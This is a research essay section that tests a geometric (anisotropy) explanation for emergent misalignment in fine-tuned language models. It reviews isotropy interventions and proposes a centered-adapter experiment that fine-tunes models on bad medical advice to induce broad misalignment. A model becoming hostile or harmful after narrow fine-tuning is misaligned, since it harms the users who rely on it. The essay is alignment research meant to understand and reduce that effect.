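If anisotropy is why narrow fine-tuning changes behavior broadly, making hidden states less anisotropic should keep the changes narrower. Researchers can alter this geometry in several ways, but no published study seems to have done so and then measured emergent misalignment. The existing experiments measured accuracy or forgetting, and some changed how variance is distributed without changing the common mean.

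### Corrections after training

The simplest method removes what a set of vectors has in common. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, developed it for static word vectors, which represent each word by one fixed vector whatever the context. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean of all the word vectors.
2. Find the main directions along which the remaining vectors vary.
3. Remove each vector's component along the first few of these directions, about one for every 100 dimensions.

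In the five sets of English word vectors examined, the mean vector was roughly a sixth to a half as long as a typical vector. The removed directions largely encoded how common a word is. After the correction, the similarity between two vectors matched human judgments of word similarity slightly better, by 1.7 points out of 100 on average.

Whitening, which Drake and Eberstadt used to compare character directions, goes further and makes the variance equal in every direction. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) subtracts the mean from sentence embeddings, the vectors a language model has already computed for whole sentences, and then whitens them.

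Both methods change only the vectors that researchers compare after the model has finished computing. Centering a copy of a model's hidden states could lower their average cosine similarity from 0.6 to 0 without changing the text the model writes or its next training step. Better similarity scores after such a correction are therefore not evidence about how updates spread.

The same correction can affect learning if a network trains on the corrected vectors. Mu and Viswanath also trained text classifiers on their word vectors, and the corrected vectors gave better results in 34 of 40 comparisons. Whitening can also be built into a language model. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) describes a 2020 method by Wenxuan Zhou and colleagues that inserts a modified form of whitening between BERT's final hidden states and the classifier that uses them. The method improved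 accuracy only minimally.

### Penalties during training

A penalty in the loss changes the weights themselves, and therefore what the model computes. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, introduced cosine regularization, which penalizes similarity between the embeddings of different tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j$$

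Here $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\hat w_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ rescaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The models used one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding. As with hidden states, lowering the average cosine amounts to shrinking the mean of the rescaled vectors. The penalty lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on a set of Wikipedia articles. It also raised BLEU, a translation score out of 100, by about one point in each direction between English and German.

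However, this penalty acts on embeddings, whereas the geometric explanation concerns hidden states. Gao and colleagues also proved that a direction with a negative dot product with every hidden state exists only if the hidden states do not surround the origin. When such a direction exists, the embeddings of rare tokens can drift along it together. In this account, the embeddings align because the hidden states are unevenly positioned around the origin, so separating the embeddings may not remove the hidden states' common mean.

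Rudman and Eickhoff's own method, I-STAR, acts on hidden states directly. During fine-tuning it collects the hidden states of a batch from all layers, computes their covariance, and scores how evenly the variance is spread. A batch usually has too few tokens for a reliable estimate, so they blend its covariance with one from 250,000 tokens of training data. The score, IsoScore\*, is a version of IsoScore that gradient descent can optimize. The loss is

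$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^{*})$$

A positive $\lambda$ encourages isotropy and a negative one discourages it. Like IsoScore, the penalty does not depend on the common mean. Rudman and Eickhoff also adapted cosine regularization to the last layer's hidden states, so their version is more relevant to the geometric explanation than the original.

| Method | Vectors it changes | Changes the model's computation | Main target |
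|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the mean and top directions | Finished word vectors | No | Mean and variance |
| Whitening | Finished sentence embeddings | No | Mean and variance |
| Cosine regularization, original | Token embeddings | Yes | Mean |
| Cosine regularization, adapted | Last-layer hidden states | Yes | Mean |
| I-STAR | Hidden states of all layers | Yes | Variance |

### Effects on accuracy

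Correcting anisotropy in pretrained transformers has brought little benefit, although early work treated it as a defect. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tested three methods: cosine regularization on the output embeddings; spectrum control, which penalizes an unembedding matrix whose singular values fall off too quickly; and a flow, an invertible network that maps hidden states onto an isotropic Gaussian distribution. They tested three BERT-type models on the nine tasks of the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. Only two of about 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level, and chance alone could have produced that many.

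Spectrum control was the only one of the three methods that made the embeddings much more isotropic, and it also hurt performance the most. In a translation model, it raised an isotropy score from about 0.88 to the maximum of 1, but BLEU fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. On a GLUE test of whether sentences are grammatical, all three models gave the same answer for every sentence. An intervention this strong would be useless for studying emergent misalignment, because if a model can't learn the narrow task, we can't test whether the narrow behavior spreads.

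Rudman and Eickhoff found that less isotropy usually improved accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, and the best value of $\lambda$ was negative for all 27 model-task pairs. I-STAR's average score was higher than ordinary fine-tuning's in 21 of them, equal in one and lower in five. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and part of that could come from the researchers having chosen among 24 combinations of I-STAR's two settings. The trend across values of $\lambda$ is better evidence that less isotropy helped. Scores tended to fall as isotropy rose, though not clearly in every task.

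Encouraging isotropy mainly affected the early layers, while the later layers remained highly anisotropic. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, and Rudman and Eickhoff suggest that enforcing isotropy throughout pretraining might have a different effect.

Their cosine regularization barely changed how evenly the variance was spread. On a movie-review task, IsoScore\* was between 0.004 and 0.007 afterwards, close to the minimum of 0. The regularization changed the mean of the last layer's hidden states, mostly in one coordinate. Rudman and Eickhoff conclude that cosine regularization "does not properly regularize isotropy", which is correct by their definition. But the geometric explanation depends on the common mean, so cosine regularization is more suitable than I-STAR for testing it.

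The adapted penalty lowered scores in 20 of the 27 combinations, usually by about a point or less. The largest drop was ALBERT's, from 71.3% to 66.0% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models can evidently still learn most tasks under a penalty on the last layer's mean.

Evening out the variance could make updates spread more, because it could shrink the differences between domains, which a model needs to learn a rule for only one domain. In the earlier example, training on one domain changed unrelated prompts 86% as much as prompts from that domain. If a penalty on uneven variance halved the squared length of the domain's mean from 0.1 to 0.05 and left the common mean at 0.6, this figure would rise to $0.6/0.65$, or 92%. Rudman and Eickhoff cite a related argument by Timothee Mickus and colleagues that isotropy is incompatible with the clusters a good classifier needs.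 It is unknown whether I-STAR has this effect in language models, but a higher IsoScore does not necessarily mean that updates spread less.

### Effects on forgetting

Forgetting is more relevant to the question than accuracy, because it affects data the model is not currently training on. *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* (Lanza, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) added an IsoScore\* penalty to image classifiers that learned their categories in stages. After the last stage, it measured how well a simple classifier could identify all the categories from the network's features. If isotropy kept new training from interfering with old knowledge, this accuracy should have risen.

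Accuracy was lower with the penalty in 13 of 18 settings, although many of the differences were small. The clearest failure came when a network learned ten categories in five stages. The weakest penalty raised IsoScore from 0.02 to 0.97 but lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 14.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Features can therefore be spread almost perfectly evenly and still contain very little information. These were small vision networks trained from scratch, and the penalty ignored the features' common mean, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

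Enforcing isotropy can help when the training data changes over time. In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026), a penalty that pushes a network's features toward an isotropic Gaussian distribution improved reinforcement learning more than the alternatives, including penalties on the features' length. The effect of isotropy seems to depend on the task and on how researchers impose it.

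Kulkarni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on language models, although they observed differences in geometry rather than creating them. They fine-tuned their 108 small models on Python code and, separately, on web pages about mathematics, then measured each model's loss on general text. They examined the unembedding matrix and also the average cosine between the last-layer hidden states of different texts, which roughly measures the common mean.

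The rank correlation between this cosine and the loss on general text was 0.69 after training on code and 0.64 after training on mathematics, but smaller models have both higher cosines and higher losses. Once the researchers controlled for the training settings, the correlation was 0.27 after code and −0.27 after mathematics. An effect of anisotropy on forgetting should not change sign with the subject of the training data. Adding the cosine to a prediction based on model size, compute and amount of pretraining data raised the explained variance by only 0.4 percentage points in either case. No other measure of the unembedding matrix or hidden states added more than 1.2 points.

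This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of anisotropy on forgetting. The largest model had 75 million parameters outside its embeddings, about 1/200 the size of the 14-billion-parameter models used in many misalignment experiments. Cosine similarities between last-layer hidden states were generally low and varied little between training setups, so any effect would have been hard to detect. Kulkarni and colleagues did not examine the middle layers, where researchers have often found the causes of emergent misalignment.

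They also correlated geometry with the loss after fine-tuning, which partly measures how good each model was to begin with, rather than with the increase in loss. A higher loss on general text also isn't the same as a change in behavior, since a model could predict web pages slightly worse and remain polite, or become hostile and predict them equally well. Kulkarni and colleagues call for experiments that manipulate geometry directly while holding other factors constant.

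### A direct test

Such an experiment would be feasible with LoRA. An ordinary adapter adds $sBAh$ to a layer's output, where $h$ is the layer's input. A centered adapter would instead add

$$sBA\,(h - m)$$

where $m$ is the average input to that layer over chat prompts on many subjects. An average over web text would be less suitable, because it would leave in the formatting that all chat prompts share. Since $B$ starts at zero, the ordinary and centered versions begin as exactly the same model and give identical answers. This avoids the main weakness of penalties, which alter the model before or during the training that researchers want to study. The only initial difference is that the centered adapter's updates no longer work through the common mean.

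Researchers could also subtract half of $m$, or a random vector $r$ of the same length. The random vector would test whether any fixed change to the adapter's input limits the spread of misalignment. It isn't a neutral control, however, since subtracting the same vector from every input makes the inputs more alike. With the squared lengths from the earlier example, a single layer would have these overlaps:

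| Input to the adapter | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with unrelated prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h - m$ | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0% |
| $h - m/2$ | 0.25 | 0.15 | 60% |
| $h$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 86% |
| $h - r$ | 1.30 | 1.20 | 92% |

If the geometric explanation is right, broad misalignment should therefore be lowest with the centered adapter, higher with the half-centered and ordinary ones, and at least as high with the random vector. A general disturbance of training would not produce this order.

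#### Matching how much the models learn

The centered adapter would learn more slowly, because its overlap within the domain is a seventh of the ordinary adapter's. Comparing the two after the same number of steps would be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein found that a lower learning rate alone eliminated 76.5% of misalignment while preserving 97.7% of performance on the training task, so any intervention that slows learning could appear to reduce misalignment for the same reason. Researchers should therefore compare the models at the same training loss and check that they give bad answers in the training domain equally often.

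Training should continue well past the first point at which the losses match. *BLOCK-EM* prevented emergent misalignment by constraining selected features during fine-tuning, but misalignment returned after additional epochs of training. A centered adapter could fail similarly, because adapters in early layers can create a new shift shared by all prompts, which later adapters would receive in their input. Measuring the mean again during training would show whether this happens.

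The starting model must also reliably become misaligned. Insecure code is poor training data for this because it has little effect on most open models. In Soligo and Turner's experiment, bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 40% on general questions, which is high enough to detect a partial reduction.

#### What to measure

The evaluation could follow *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, which measures misalignment on general questions, the narrow behavior in the training domain, and how well models learn harmless tasks under the same method. The harmless tasks would show whether centering simply makes learning harder. Some of the general questions should mention health, because centering might leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

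A second set of runs should fine-tune the model on good medical advice. If anisotropy spreads every kind of change, centering should also reduce the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes. The good and bad answers should have similar lengths, since Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length produced most of an apparent recovery from misalignment.

Centering the adapter's input leaves the hidden states aligned. Researchers could test the effect of less aligned hidden states throughout the model by first training it on general text with a cosine penalty on every layer, then fine-tuning it on the bad advice. A control model would need the same additional training without the penalty, because that training alone could weaken the model's safety behavior. Another control could penalize alignment with a random direction.

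If most of the broad misalignment disappeared at equal training loss while the bad medical advice remained, that would be the first direct evidence for the strong version of the geometric explanation. A smaller reduction would support only the weak version. If nothing changed, the common mean of the adapters' inputs could not be spreading the misalignment.
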